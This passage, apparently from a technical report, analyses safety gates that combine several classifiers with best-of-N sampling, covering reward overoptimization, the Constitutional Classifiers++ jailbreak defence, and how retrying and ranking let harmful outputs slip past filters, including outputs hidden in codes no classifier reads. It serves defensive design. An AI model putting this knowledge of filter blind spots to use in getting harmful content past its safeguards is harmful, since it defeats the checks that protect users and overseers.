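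These figures overstate how well every rule that combines classifiers performs, because real classifiers do not err independently. In the city council study, three classifiers built on the same model were right 84.7%, 86.7% and 85.2% of the time. If their errors were independent, a majority vote would be right about 94% of the time, but it was right 87.7% of the time. The tables also describe screening one output at a time, and rare misses matter more when choosing among many candidates.

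### Experiments with reward models

Researchers have compared some of these rules in experiments on best-of-N selection, using reward models instead of safety classifiers. They measured whether the system chose good or correct answers, not whether it released harmful ones.

Coste and colleagues tested the mean and a variance penalty alongside the minimum in the 2023 experiments described earlier, which used five retrained reward models and up to 12,500 candidates. They ran the tests once with clean training labels and once with 25% of the labels reversed, to imitate how often human raters disagree.

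With clean labels, the mean, the minimum and the uncertainty penalty all improved final quality by up to about 30% over a single reward model, and none led to overoptimization. With noisy labels, the improvement reached about 75%, but of the three, only the mean led to overoptimization. Sets of four and five reward models performed similarly in most cases, while sets of three did noticeably worse.

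The number of candidates probably explains why the noise result seems to contradict the normal-score example, where the mean tolerated one bad classifier in five. With 12,500 candidates, one reward model will mistakenly give some response a very high score, and an extreme error can raise the average of the five scores enough for that response to be chosen. The error doesn't affect the minimum unless all five models share it, as models with the same pretraining sometimes do.

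In 2025 and 2026, researchers looked for ways to be cautious without a full set of separate reward models. Liu and colleagues fitted a single reward model to human comparisons from a data set with 1,500 raters in 75 countries, allowing for differences in the raters' reliability. They generated 128 answers to each of 805 prompts, selected answers by the lower confidence bound on the reward, and graded the choices with a separate reward model, Eurus-RM-7B. Across four variants of best-of-N and five values of N, selecting by the bound led to a better grade in 17 of 20 comparisons.

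The gains were small, however, ranging from 0.7% to 2.2% for ordinary best-of-N. The bound also failed to stop overoptimization. The grade of the chosen answers fell from 299.8 with 40 candidates to 249.7 with 128, almost exactly as much as without the bound. The most likely reason is that the bound accounts for limited data, while the chosen answers benefited from errors that more data of the same kind would not correct.

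Yu and colleagues had more success with "caution", a penalty on unusual responses. A second, smaller network learns to predict the internal features that the reward model computes for ordinary responses. Its predictions are accurate for responses like those it trained on and poor for strange ones, so the prediction error, α(y), measures how unfamiliar a response is. The system chooses the response with the highest r(y) − λα(y). If the score measured risk instead of reward, the system would add the penalty rather than subtract it.

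On GSM8K, the penalty raised accuracy with 512 candidates from 71.5% to 81.1%, and raised the best accuracy at any number of candidates to 82.6%. A version that predicted a random network's features instead of the reward model's helped much less.

The penalty also helped on harder problems, although the second network was trained only on GSM8K. But the reward model itself hurt performance on the harder problems.

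| Accuracy with 512 candidates | Reward model only | Penalty only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 71.5% | 80.3% | 81.1% |
| MATH-500 | 8.5% | 11.9% | 10.1% |
| BigBench-Hard | 1.7% | 22.1% | 11.0% |

In one case, the reward model scored a long, wrong answer that ignored the required format highest among 1,000 responses, and the penalty moved it down to 996th place. Part of the benefit may therefore come from favoring the expected format, which correct answers to these problems usually follow.

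Yu and colleagues expect their results to carry over to safety, but they did not test this. The results may not carry over, because a strange response to a mathematics problem is often wrong, whereas a harmful response can look ordinary, such as clear instructions in numbered steps. If a model readily gives such instructions, they are typical outputs for it, and a penalty on unfamiliar outputs would not lower their scores. The method may work better against outputs that attackers have disguised with codes or odd formatting.

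A third approach builds caution into training. Direct preference optimization trains a language model on pairs of preferred and rejected responses, without a separate reward model. *Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution* divides these pairs among several copies of the model. The system's probability of generating a response is based on the lowest probability any copy assigns to it, after an adjustment that puts the copies on a common scale, so a response is likely only if every copy makes it reasonably likely.

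The resulting Llama model beat the model it started from in 76% of comparisons, against 71% and 70% for two other cautious training methods. For Mistral, the figures were 87%, 83% and 72%. Adding copies helped only up to a point, because more copies meant fewer training examples for each. An engineer who trains several safety classifiers on separate parts of a data set faces the same trade-off between the variety of the classifiers and the accuracy of each one.

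The number of attempts the method needs can also signal when to abstain. The method draws responses from one copy and rejects those to which the others assign low probability, so it needs more attempts when the copies' probabilities differ more. The paper suggests, as future work, answering "I do not know" once the attempts run out.

### Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers++

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes a gate that averages scores and that Anthropic designed for real use. It guards against jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get round a model's safeguards, and checks for responses that help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The gate examines one response as the model writes it and does not choose among candidates.

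The first stage is a linear probe, a very cheap classifier that reads the model's internal activations. If the probe's score is above a threshold, a second classifier, fine-tuned from Claude Haiku 4.5, examines the conversation. The final score is a weighted average of the two on the log-odds scale:

z = 0.55 z_probe + 0.45 z_classifier.

This differs from the worst-case rule in two ways. First, the second classifier scores only responses that trigger the probe, so it cannot block anything the probe passes. Second, when a response has both scores, a low one can offset a high one, so a harmful response can still get through even if one classifier scores it correctly. If the probe gave a probability of 0.90 and the second classifier 0.02, the combined figure would be 0.37, whereas the maximum would be 0.90.

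Averaging was still a reasonable choice, because both classifiers cover the same harms and each performs well alone. On about 7,000 exchanges from earlier jailbreak attempts, an average of the probe and a small external classifier let fewer attacks through than either did alone. It also beat an average of two external classifiers. The probe's scores were less correlated with the external classifiers' scores than those were with each other, which fits the view that having different kinds of classifiers matters more than having many. Cunningham and colleagues did not compare averaging with taking the maximum score.

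Anthropic then ran the system on real traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5 from December 1, 2025 to January 1, 2026. This was a shadow deployment, in which a system normally scores traffic without acting on it. The probe sent about 5.5% of traffic to the second stage, and the system flagged 0.05% of queries. The first generation of Constitutional Classifiers had refused 0.38%.

That comparison makes the progress on refusals look larger than it was. Cunningham and colleagues built their own version of the older design, which refused 0.073%. Two intermediate designs refused 0.038% and 0.036%, less than the final system. The clearest gain was in computation, as the final system needed only 3.5% as much as the older design. The flag rate includes any requests that deserved refusal, so it does not measure false flags alone. It is also not comparable with the figure for Claude Fable 5, which counted sessions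 instead of queries and covered more subjects.

Testers spent an estimated 1,736 hours attacking the final system. In about 198,000 attempts, they found one serious vulnerability and no single method that could extract detailed answers to all eight target questions. They would have found about four vulnerabilities at the older design's rate of 13 in 695,000 attempts. The result is encouraging, but a difference of three could be partly luck.

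### The case for maximin and the charge of pessimism

The worst-case rule is an application of maximin, a principle decision theorists have debated for decades. Under maximin, a decision maker chooses the option whose worst possible outcome is best. Abraham Wald brought the principle into statistics in the 1940s and set it out in *Statistical Decision Functions* (1950). He treated a statistical problem as a game against nature, in which the statistician picks a procedure without knowing the true state of the world. When nobody can justify a probability for each state, limiting the worst expected loss still gives a guarantee that does not depend on guessing those probabilities.

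Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler gave the principle a different foundation in *Maxmin expected utility with non-unique prior* (1989). They started from the way people treat unknown probabilities. Many people would rather bet on a coin they know to be fair than on one with an unknown bias, whichever side they have to bet on. No single probability for the second coin explains this, because it would have to make both heads and tails less likely than one half. A set of probabilities does explain it, if the person judges each bet by the least favorable member:

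choose the act f that maximizes min over p in C of E_p[u(f)],

where C is the set of probabilities and u measures how good each outcome is. Gilboa and Schmeidler proved that anyone whose preferences satisfy certain axioms must choose in this way. The most distinctive axiom is a taste for hedging: if two acts are equally good, a mixture of their outcomes is at least as good as either. Another says that mixing both acts with the same certain outcome does not change which one is better.

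In a release gate, the classifiers correspond to C, and each provides one possible probability of harm. The theorem supports acting on the highest probability, but only for a person who accepts the axioms. It also does not determine which classifiers belong in the set. C describes one person's uncertainty, and there is no reason to expect it to match the models an engineer has installed.

The main objection to maximin is that it is far too pessimistic. The economist John Harsanyi argued in 1975 that following it in ordinary life leads to absurd decisions. Someone offered a dull job at home and a much better one in another city would have to refuse the better job if taking it required a flight, because the plane might crash, even though crashes are very rare. Blocking a useful answer because one classifier out of ten gives it a high score may be the same mistake.

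One reply is that the objection applies to an unlimited set of possibilities. In Gilboa and Schmeidler's version, the set C can be limited to credible probability distributions, and none of these has to make a crash likely. Similarly, an engineer can leave out classifiers that flag nearly everything. This reply is sound, but the difficulty then lies in choosing which distributions or classifiers to include.

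Where one miss could be disastrous, an operator may reasonably accept many needless refusals by setting a low threshold, which is possible with any of the rules. Even then, the maximum may not be the best use of a given number of refusals. In the example with two working classifiers, the mean prevented more harm than the maximum with the same burden on users.

There are also less extreme criteria. Leonid Hurwicz proposed weighing the worst case against the best, with a weight that reflects the decision maker's caution. For two classifiers, the disagreement penalty r̄ + λs does the same, because it gives the higher score a weight of (1 + λ)/2 and the lower one a weight of (1 − λ)/2. Leonard Savage proposed minimizing the greatest regret, where regret is the gap between the result of a choice and the best result another choice would have achieved.

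These criteria give different answers for the earlier table of miss rates. Suppose an operator must choose between the maximum and the mean without knowing whether both classifiers detect the harm or one is blind to it. Under maximin, the operator would choose the maximum, because its worst miss rate is 71%, compared with 82% for the mean. Under the regret criterion, the operator would choose the mean, because its miss rate is at most 11 points higher than the maximum's, while the maximum's can be 20 points higher than the mean's. If the mean plus half a standard deviation is also an option, its greatest regret is only about 5 points.

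The answer also depends on which possibilities the operator considers. If both classifiers may be blind, every rule in the table misses 99% of harmful outputs in the worst case, so maximin ranks them equally.

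## How choosing among many candidates turns rare misses into likely releases

The miss rates compared so far are for classifiers that screen one output at a time. A release gate screens N candidates, and only one has to pass. The gate can therefore release harmful outputs often even if its classifiers together rarely miss one, because each extra candidate is another chance for a harmful output to pass. Ranking the candidates that pass can also favor the harmful ones.

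### Retrying until something passes

Suppose a user finds a prompt that makes the model produce harmful output nearly every time, and the system keeps generating until something passes. Let m be the joint miss rate, which is the share of harmful outputs that every classifier passes. If each attempt has the same independent chance, at least one of N harmful outputs passes with probability

1 − (1 − m)^N.

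With 20 candidates, the chance that at least one harmful output gets past every classifier is 64% if the joint miss rate is 5%, and 2% if it is 0.1%. To keep that chance below 1%, the classifiers would need a joint miss rate of about 0.05%.

*A Voter-Based Stochastic Rejection-Method Framework for Asymptotically Safe Language Model Outputs* (Watts and Sokol, 2024) describes an early formal version of retrying. A language model proposes a reply, and n checkers vote on whether to accept it. The checkers are copies of one model with the same instructions, so their votes differ only because their outputs are partly random. If at least k checkers disapprove, the system generates a new reply and the checkers vote again, until a reply passes. Setting k to 1 gives every checker a veto. The design has no limit on attempts and no option to abstain, so if every reply were harmful and the checkers had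 any chance of passing one, the system would eventually release a harmful reply.

The outcome is very different if the model is mostly safe, because a safe candidate usually passes first. Iyengar (2026), in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, derived an exact formula for a system that picks at random among the candidates its verifier accepts. The paper applies it to correct and incorrect answers in mathematics, science and code, but it works equally well for safe and harmful outputs. Let h be the share of the model's outputs that are harmful and φ the share of safe outputs that the gate blocks. One output passes with probability s = hm + (1 − h)(1 − φ), and the system releases a harmful output with probability

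(hm / s) × (1 − (1 − s)^N).

The first factor is the share of passing outputs that are harmful, and it does not depend on N. The second is the chance that at least one output passes. The table uses a joint miss rate of 5% and a false-flag rate of 10%.

| Share of outputs that are harmful | Harmful release, 1 candidate | Harmful release, 20 candidates |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 5% | 64% |
| 99% | 5% | 59% |
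| 90% | 4.5% | 32% |
| 50% | 2.5% | 5.3% |
| 5% | 0.25% | 0.29% |

With a mostly safe model, retrying adds almost no risk. The danger is concentrated in prompts for which safe candidates are scarce.

Both formulas assume that the joint miss rate is the same for every prompt. If the classifiers missed every harmful output on 5% of prompts and none on the rest, the average would still be 5%, but 20 attempts would release something harmful on only 5% of prompts, compared with 64% if the rate were uniform. Iyengar found a similarly large gap in mathematics, where Llama-3-8B-Instruct solved an average problem 27% of the time. If all problems were equally hard, the model would have a 96% chance of at least one correct answer in ten tries. The actual figure was 61%, because the model almost never solved 44 of the 128 problems. The 64% is therefore an upper limit on the chance of a harmful release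 in 20 attempts when the joint miss rate averages 5%. An attacker who can reword the request may still find one of the prompts on which the classifiers miss everything.

A long run of blocked candidates suggests that the next one to pass will be harmful. Suppose 1% of prompts produce only harmful outputs and the rest are like the last row of the table. If the first candidate passes, it is harmful about 0.4% of the time. If the first three fail and the fourth passes, the figure is 15%. If nine fail and the tenth passes, it is above 99.9%, because nine failures make it nearly certain that the prompt is one that produces only harmful outputs.

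Rao, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Mining or Synthesis?*, observed a milder version of this in mathematics. They grouped problems by how many attempts a model needed before its answers included both a pass and a failure, then had human experts recheck answers that an automatic verifier had passed. The experts rejected 28% of these answers on problems that needed two attempts, 35% on those that needed three or four, and 49% on those that needed five to eight. Two language models also rechecked the answers and found errors in at most 24% of any group. Given this pattern, an operator could abstain after a few failures or apply a stricter threshold to later attempts.

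### Safety hacking

Most systems rank the candidates that pass instead of picking one at random, and ranking can make a miss more likely to be released even when many candidates are safe. *Best of mini-N in-loop Sampling* counted how often ordinary best-of-N returned an unacceptable response that its reward model rated as acceptable. On 1,000 prompts built from film reviews, the count rose from 104 with one candidate to 210 with 32, although average quality improved.

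Wachi and colleagues analyzed this problem for gates that filter candidates with a safety classifier and then pick the one with the highest reward. They call it safety hacking when such a gate releases a harmful output that passed the filter. For a given prompt, the filter's errors determine how often the model generates a harmful output that passes, and the reward model determines how often such an output scores higher than every safe output that passes.

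For any reward level c, let Ψ_A(c) be the probability that a single generated output is in A and has a reward above c, and define Ψ_B(c) in the same way. The probability of releasing a harmful output is at least

(1 − Ψ_A(c))^N − (1 − Ψ_A(c) − Ψ_B(c))^N

and at most

1 − (1 − Ψ_B(c))^N + (1 − Ψ_A(c) − Ψ_B(c))^N.

The lower bound is the chance that at least one admitted harmful candidate scores above c and no admitted safe candidate does, so a harmful one must win. The upper bound comes from the opposite case, where at least one admitted safe candidate scores above c and no admitted harmful one does, so a safe one must win. Both bounds hold for every c, so c can be chosen separately to make each as tight as possible.

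Suppose the reward model never scores an admitted safe output above c, but 1% of all outputs are harmful, admitted, and scored above c. The chance of releasing a harmful output is then at least 63% with 100 candidates and at least 99% with 500.

Wachi and colleagues also prove that the probability of releasing a harmful output approaches 100% as N grows if there are reward levels, rising with N, at which N × Ψ_A shrinks to zero while N × Ψ_B grows without limit. These products are the expected numbers of safe and harmful candidates above the level. Among the highest-scoring admitted outputs, harmful ones must therefore outnumber safe ones by an ever-growing factor. This happens, for example, if the reward model's errors are normally distributed and vary more on admitted harmful outputs than on admitted safe ones, even if the harmful outputs are worse on average.

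Average accuracy does not show whether the condition holds. Wachi and colleagues use a proof example in which a model has only two possible outputs, a safe one and a harmful one, and generates the harmful one with probability ε. The filter passes both, and the reward model scores the harmful one slightly higher. As ε approaches zero, so do the average errors of the filter and the reward model. But the system releases the harmful output whenever it appears among the N candidates, which happens with probability 1 − (1 − ε)^N. If ε is 0.1%, a harmful release becomes 95% likely with about 3,000 candidates.

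This matters only if the model generates harmful outputs at least occasionally, as many models seem to. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) tested several models on 313 harmful requests without trying to bypass their safeguards. Llama-3.1-8B produced a harmful output for 1.6% of the requests when it answered each once, and for 74% when it answered each 10,000 times. The second figure may be too high, because a language model judged the outputs. If that judge wrongly flagged one safe output in 10,000, it would mark 63% of requests as having a harmful answer even if none did.

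### The experiments on safety hacking

Wachi and colleagues first tested the theory in a simulation where they controlled every error. Of the candidates, 39% were safe and admitted, 1% were harmful and admitted, and the filter correctly rejected the other 60%. The safe admitted candidates had a true reward of 0.8 and the harmful ones 0.2. The reward model's errors had a standard deviation of 0.2 on the safe ones and 1.0 on the harmful ones.

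The share of released outputs that were harmful rose from 2.3% with one candidate to 99.96% with 8,192, while the average true reward fell from about 0.79 to 0.20. At 1,000 candidates, the bounds put the probability of a harmful release between about 57% and 76%. Picking at random among the admitted candidates kept the harmful share near 2.3% for every number of candidates.

One comparison kept the same filter and changed only the reward model. When the reward model's errors varied equally on safe and harmful candidates, harmful releases fell to zero by the time there were 32 candidates to choose from. The filter classified about 99% of outputs correctly in both cases, so no one could have predicted from its accuracy which reward model would make a harmful release almost certain.

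In the main experiment, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct generated responses to the 714 test prompts, and a reward model called Beaver ranked the responses that passed Llama Guard 3. Nobody had labeled the responses by hand, so the experiment used a classifier from the safety benchmark HarmBench to judge which were harmful. The share of released responses that were harmful rose from 9.1% with one candidate per prompt to 13.4% with 256. When Wachi and colleagues replaced Beaver with another reward model, Skywork, but kept the same responses and filter, the share fell to 6.8%.

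A harmful release can happen because every admitted candidate is harmful or because a harmful candidate outranks a safe one. At 256 candidates, the first case accounted for 1.6% of releases under both reward models, and the second accounted for 11.7% under Beaver and 5.3% under Skywork. One likely reason harmful candidates outrank safe ones is that most safe replies to harmful requests are refusals, which a reward model ranks low if it strongly favors helpful-looking answers.

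With a second filter, ShieldGemma, the increase was smaller, from 12.1% to 14.8%. These figures leave out prompts on which the system abstained, and abstention fell from 14% to 1% over the same range. As a share of all prompts, harmful releases rose from about 10% to 15%. An operator who looks only at released outputs will therefore underestimate how much adding candidates increases harmful releases.

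This is good evidence that ranking matters, but the absolute rates are less reliable. The HarmBench classifier makes mistakes, and each false flag on an admitted response counts as a filter miss. The prompts also came from collections of harmful requests, so ordinary users would trigger far fewer harmful releases.

The study of simulated robot control described earlier found a similar pattern when it applied the filter-then-rank rule to saved decisions, using a simulator with deliberately noisy predictions as the filter. The rule chose an unsafe action that the filter had passed in 95 decisions when there were 5 candidates, and in 161 when there were 75. These counts leave out decisions in which no candidate passed the filter. Adding candidates can only make such decisions rarer, so part of the increase may come from counting more decisions.

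The overall results were less alarming. In the study's main test, the system ranked actions by a mix of predicted safety and progress on the task. Across all 60 tasks, going from one candidate to 75 reduced the share of runs with a safety violation from 10.3% to 9.1%, even with the simulator's errors, although violations rose sharply on some tasks. With an accurate simulator, the share fell to 4.5%, so the errors removed most of the benefit of adding candidates.

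### Limiting how strongly the system favors high scores

If ranking amplifies the filter's errors, a system can limit the damage by ranking less aggressively. Wachi and colleagues measure aggressiveness by comparing the system's choices with a random pick among admitted outputs. Let π(y) be the probability that the system releases y and π₀(y) the probability that a random pick would. Their measure is

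C = Σ_y π(y)² / π₀(y).

C is 1 for a random pick and 10 for a system that picks at random from the top tenth of admitted outputs. For best-of-N, C is about N/2 when all N candidates pass, so C grows without limit as N increases.

Let κ be the share of admitted outputs that are harmful. Wachi and colleagues prove that the system's probability of releasing a harmful output differs from κ by at most

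√((C − 1) κ (1 − κ)).

This bound does not depend on N, so a system with a fixed limit on C can generate any number of candidates without the risk approaching certainty.

They limit C with constrained pessimistic sampling. The method first clips rewards to a fixed range. It then gives each admitted candidate a weight of max(0, (r − λ)/β), where r is the clipped reward, β sets the amount of caution, and λ makes the weights average 1. The system draws its output at random according to these weights. This guarantees that C is at most 1 + R/β, where R is the width of the reward range.

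In the simulation, R was 4 and β was 1, so C was at most 5. With κ at 2.5%, the guarantee allows a harmful release rate of up to 34%. The observed rate was much lower, between 1.5% and 2.4% at every N. With β at 0.02, which makes selection close to ordinary best-of-N, the rate was 15% at 8,192 candidates.

The limit on C cannot remove harmful outputs that the filter has passed, because the weights depend only on the reward, and the reward does not identify the filter's mistakes. Even a random pick from the outputs that pass is harmful with probability κ. Lowering κ requires a better filter. Average accuracy does help here, because κ is at most e² / (b²q), where e is the filter's root-mean-square error, b is the safety score needed to pass, and q is the share of outputs that pass. With e = 0.1, b = 0.95 and q = 0.8, κ is at most 1.4%.

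Limiting C also loses some of the benefit of a good reward model. With the Skywork reward model and 256 candidates, constrained pessimistic sampling released harmful responses 8.7% of the time, compared with 6.8% for ordinary best-of-N. The method is best seen as protection against a reward model whose highest scores favor harmful outputs.

The robot study tested a simpler version, which picks an action at random but makes higher-scoring actions more likely to be picked. With 75 candidates, the best settings reduced violations from 7.8% to 5.2% for one kind of simulator error and from 9.5% to 7.2% for another. No single setting was best on every measure for every kind of error.

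### Several classifiers and ranking by the worst-case score

Wachi and colleagues used one filter at a time, so extending their results to a set of classifiers is an inference. That inference is safe for the theorems, because the proofs use only the sets A and B and the rewards within them, regardless of how the filter decides what to admit. With several classifiers and a veto, the outputs that every classifier passes are divided into A, the safe ones, and B, the harmful ones. A single generated output falls in B with probability h × m, where h is the harmful share and m is the joint miss rate.

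A good second classifier makes B smaller, but enough candidates still make a harmful release likely. In the earlier example, 1% of outputs were harmful but were admitted and outscored every safe one, so 100 candidates gave a 63% chance of a harmful release. A second classifier that caught 90% of these outputs would reduce the chance to 10%, but 1,000 candidates would raise it to 63% again. *Cheap Verifiers, Large Blind Spots* (2026) reports a simulation that suggests the gain can be smaller than expected. Four verifiers with independent blind spots, any of which could reject an item, cut the effective blind-spot rate from 0.76 to 0.40, compared with the roughly 0.24 predicted by multiplying their individual rates. Classifiers that share blind spots, as in the model analyzed in *Partially Correlated Verifier Cascades in LLM Harnesses* (2026), would shrink B even less.

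An extra classifier also removes safe candidates from A when it flags them by mistake. If it blocks the most helpful safe answers, such as detailed and accurate medical advice, the remaining safe candidates may not be helpful enough to outrank a harmful one. This can raise the chance of a harmful release on that prompt.

The other form of the gate uses no reward model and releases the candidate with the lowest worst-case score. The theorems also cover this form if the reward is the worst-case score with its sign reversed. The "upper tail of the reward" is then the bottom of the risk scale, so the outcome depends on which outputs receive the lowest worst-case scores.

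The candidates with the lowest worst-case scores are usually safe. If plain refusals and harmless answers fill the bottom of the scale, adding candidates makes a harmful release less likely. But the risk rises with the number of candidates when some harmful outputs have lower worst-case scores than every safe answer. Suppose every safe answer to a prompt about a sensitive subject has a worst-case score of at least 0.02, because the subject alone raises the scores. Suppose also that one output in 1,000 hides harmful instructions in a code that no classifier can read, and every classifier scores it below 0.02. The system releases such an output whenever it generates one, which happens 2% of the time with 20 candidates and 63% with 1,000. A stricter threshold would not help, because it would block the safe answers first.

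Both forms are therefore vulnerable, but to different errors. Filtering and then ranking by reward fails when the classifiers pass harmful outputs and the reward model scores them above the other candidates. Ranking by worst-case score, the more evasive form, fails only when all the classifiers make extreme errors on the same output. That should be rarer, which is an advantage, although no experiment has compared the two forms with several safety classifiers.

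### Choosing the number of candidates

A larger N makes abstention rarer and may improve the best safe candidate, but it also creates more chances to select a candidate that the classifiers wrongly score as safe. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) calls the point beyond which further optimization lowers true quality the hacking threshold, and recommends operating there. This point does not always exist, because quality can also keep rising or fall from the start.

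Gui, Shao and colleagues (2026) explain in *Whether or Where?* that the outcome of best-of-N selection depends mainly on the top 1/N of the score distribution. With 64 candidates, the winner comes from the highest-scoring 1% of the model's outputs nearly half the time. A fault confined to that 1% would hardly change a classifier's average accuracy, but it could decide what the system releases.

The effect of a large N also depends on the kind of error. If errors are normally distributed and equally large on good and bad outputs, more candidates always help. If errors are occasionally huge, best-of-N does no better than a random pick once N is large enough. If errors are largest on the worst outputs, it can do worse than random, as happened in the simulation by Wachi and colleagues. Gui and colleagues found such failures to be rare in public data for several tasks and reward models, and all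 of them occurred in code generation. This is reassuring about reward models in general, but the data measured correctness, and nobody was trying to make harmful answers look safe.

The practical advice is to choose a cap on N, the number of candidates per prompt, using half of a set of labeled outputs and to test it on the other half. A test with 256 outputs per prompt can't show for certain how the system will behave with 1,000. A fault in the top 0.1% of scores can affect at most 2% of selections with 20 candidates but up to 63% with 1,000, so a system can look safe when tested with few candidates and fail with more.

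*Efficient Best-of-N Policy Evaluation for Inference-Time Alignment* (Schweisthal, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that evaluates best-of-N selection with only one labeled response per prompt. The method generates more responses without labels, uses their scores to estimate how often each labeled response would be selected at a given N, and weights its label accordingly. It then calculates a lower confidence bound on the improvement over a single response for each N and chooses the N with the highest bound, or one candidate if no bound is positive. This reduced harmful choices of N in tests on GSM8K, where the reward model's scores kept rising after accuracy had peaked.

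The method is less precise for large N, because few labeled responses would be chosen from among many candidates. In a synthetic test, the confidence interval was almost nine times as wide with 256 candidates as with 8. The method also guarantees only that the system is probably no worse than it would be with one candidate, and a one-candidate system may be unsafe. An operator using the method for a release gate would have to decide how to value abstentions, since counting them as successes would favor a small N and counting them as failures would favor a large one.

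An operator can also limit ranking and retrying separately. A system that generates candidates in batches of four and stops at the first batch with a passing candidate never ranks more than four at once. That limits the search for extreme scores on ordinary prompts. But on a prompt that produces only harmful outputs, five batches of four carry the same 64% risk as 20 candidates generated together, so the operator also needs to cap the total number of attempts. Once both limits are fixed, the operator has to set the threshold for the whole procedure, because a miss rate measured on single outputs does not measure how often the procedure will select a harmful output that the classifiers missed.

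## Setting the release threshold from labelled data

An operator can measure how often the whole procedure releases something harmful by running it on sample prompts and having people label the results. *Conformal Risk Control* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2022) shows how to use such labels to set a threshold that guarantees a limit on the average rate of harmful releases, however inaccurate the classifiers are and however closely their errors are related. Its tests covered images and question answering, so applying the method to a worst-case release gate is an inference, but a fairly safe one because the proof makes no assumption about how a system produces its outputs. *Taming Variability* (2025) already uses the method for a language-model gate that can release an answer, abstain, generate another or escalate, but that gate relies on a single score.

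### The threshold rule

Let α be the highest acceptable fraction of all prompts that result in a harmful release. The operator fixes the model, the classifiers and the number of candidates N, then takes these steps.

1. Collect n prompts from the same source as the prompts the system will face. With their labels they form the calibration set, which must play no part in training the classifiers.
2. For each prompt, generate N candidates and choose the one with the lowest worst-case score.
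3. Record that score, and have people label the chosen candidate as harmful or safe.
4. For each threshold t, count the prompts whose chosen candidate is harmful and scores at or below t. Call this count H(t).
5. Set the threshold as high as possible while keeping (H(t) + 1) / (n + 1) ≤ α.

With a 1% limit and 999 labeled prompts, the last step requires H(t) + 1 to be at most 10, so it allows at most 9 harmful releases in calibration. The threshold is then just below the tenth-lowest score among the harmful choices. If fewer than ten choices are harmful, every threshold meets the limit.

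The proof starts by adding the next user's prompt to the 999 calibration prompts, which makes 1,000. The system releases something harmful for the new prompt only if the candidate it chooses is harmful and scores lower than the tenth-lowest harmful choice in the calibration set. That candidate is then one of the ten lowest-scoring harmful choices among all 1,000 prompts. If the prompts are exchangeable, meaning that every order of them is equally likely, each of the 1,000 is equally likely to be the new one. The chance of a harmful release is therefore at most 10 in 1,000.

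People label only the winner of each set of N candidates, so the count already includes the effect of selection. With 20 candidates and three classifiers, 999 prompts require 59,940 scores but only 999 labels. The guarantee holds only for the procedure the operator tested, so a threshold set with 4 candidates per prompt does not have it for 20.

The rule treats the worst-case score as if it came from a single classifier. Kotte (2026) proves in *When Can Conformal Risk Control Certify LLM Outputs?* that this kind of calibration stays valid for any fixed function of several scores, as long as nobody fitted the function to the calibration set. The maximum meets this condition because it needs no fitting.

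The 1% limit holds on average over all the calibration sets the operator might have drawn, so the true rate for a particular set can be higher. If harmful choices are common enough for the limit to matter, about 46% of calibration sets of this size give a true rate above 1%, and about 7% give one above 1.5%. Angelopoulos and colleagues measured this kind of spread on images of gut polyps, where the loss was the fraction of polyp pixels that a model missed. With a limit of 10% and 1,000 calibration images, the loss averaged 9.87% over 1,000 random splits of the data, with a standard deviation of 1.14 percentage points.

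### How many labels a strict limit needs

Even with no harmful releases in calibration, the left side of the rule is 1/(n + 1). A limit of 1% therefore requires at least 99 labeled prompts, a limit of 0.1% at least 999, and a limit of one in a million at least 999,999. With fewer prompts, no threshold satisfies the rule, and the system has to abstain every time.

Using the minimum number of calibration prompts also makes the gate strict, because the threshold has to fall below the score of every harmful choice in the calibration set. One mislabeled or unusually low-scoring output can then make the gate block most of what users ask for. With 999 prompts instead of 99, a 1% limit allows nine such outputs.

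An operator can avoid some labeling by deciding in advance on the highest threshold worth considering. The gate would block any chosen output that scores above it, so nobody needs to label those outputs. The operator still needs the same number of prompts.

### Choosing the most helpful candidate that passes

The proof requires the loss to be monotone, which here means that raising the threshold can never turn a harmful release into a harmless result. This is true when the system chooses the candidate with the lowest worst-case score, because the threshold does not affect that choice. Raising the threshold can change an abstention into a release, but it cannot replace one output with another.

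It can do so when a reward model picks the most helpful candidate that passes. Suppose one prompt yields these three.

| Candidate | Worst-case score | Reward | Harmful |
|---|---|---|---|
| D | 0.10 | 0.5 | No |
| E | 0.30 | 0.7 | Yes |
| F | 0.50 | 0.9 | No |

The system releases D at a threshold of 0.20, E at 0.40, and F at 0.60. Only E is harmful, so the harm appears and then disappears as the threshold rises.

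Angelopoulos and colleagues show that without monotone losses, their rule can have an expected loss close to the maximum. Aldirawi, Li and Guo (2026), in *Conformal Risk Control under Non-Monotone Losses*, attribute this failure to trying many thresholds, some of which may look safe by luck. Suppose the true rate of harmful releases is 2% at every threshold that releases anything, and the results at different thresholds are independent. With 999 prompts, each threshold has about a 0.5% chance of showing 9 or fewer harmful releases and so seeming to meet a 1% limit. By their formula, an operator who tries 1,000 thresholds has about a 99% chance of finding at least one such threshold. The risk is much lower with real thresholds, because neighboring ones release nearly the same outputs.

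One fix is to use a monotone envelope, which counts a prompt as harmful at threshold t if the system would release something harmful at t or any stricter threshold. In the example, the prompt then counts as harmful at 0.60 as well as 0.40. This restores the full guarantee but makes the gate stricter than necessary. It also requires people to label every candidate that would win at some threshold, instead of one per prompt.

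Replacing the loss with a monotone upper bound may make the system only slightly more cautious. *Conformal Language Modeling via Posterior Sampling* (Emmenegger, Olausson and colleagues, 2026) calibrated a system that samples several answers, discards those below a confidence threshold, and picks at random among the remaining answers and an option to abstain. Because a stricter threshold can remove a correct answer and leave the wrong ones, the paper also used a monotone upper bound. The bound had a negligible effect on the system's caution in tests on writing biographies and solving mathematics problems. However, the system did not rank answers by a reward model, and with such ranking the selected answer can change more abruptly as the threshold changes.

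*Learn then Test* (2021) introduced a method of the same name that does not need monotone losses. For each threshold, it tests the hypothesis that the harm rate is above the limit, and accepts the threshold only if the test rejects that hypothesis. In the version that Kotte uses, the operator starts with the strictest threshold, loosens it step by step, and stops at the first one that fails. The fixed order prevents the lucky picks that Aldirawi and colleagues describe.

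This method also gives a stronger guarantee, because it keeps the true rate at or below α with a chosen probability, such as 95%, instead of on average. This requires more evidence. With 999 prompts and a limit of 1%, an exact binomial test at the 95% level allows 4 harmful releases instead of 9. For a limit of one in a million, the test needs about three million prompts with no harmful releases.

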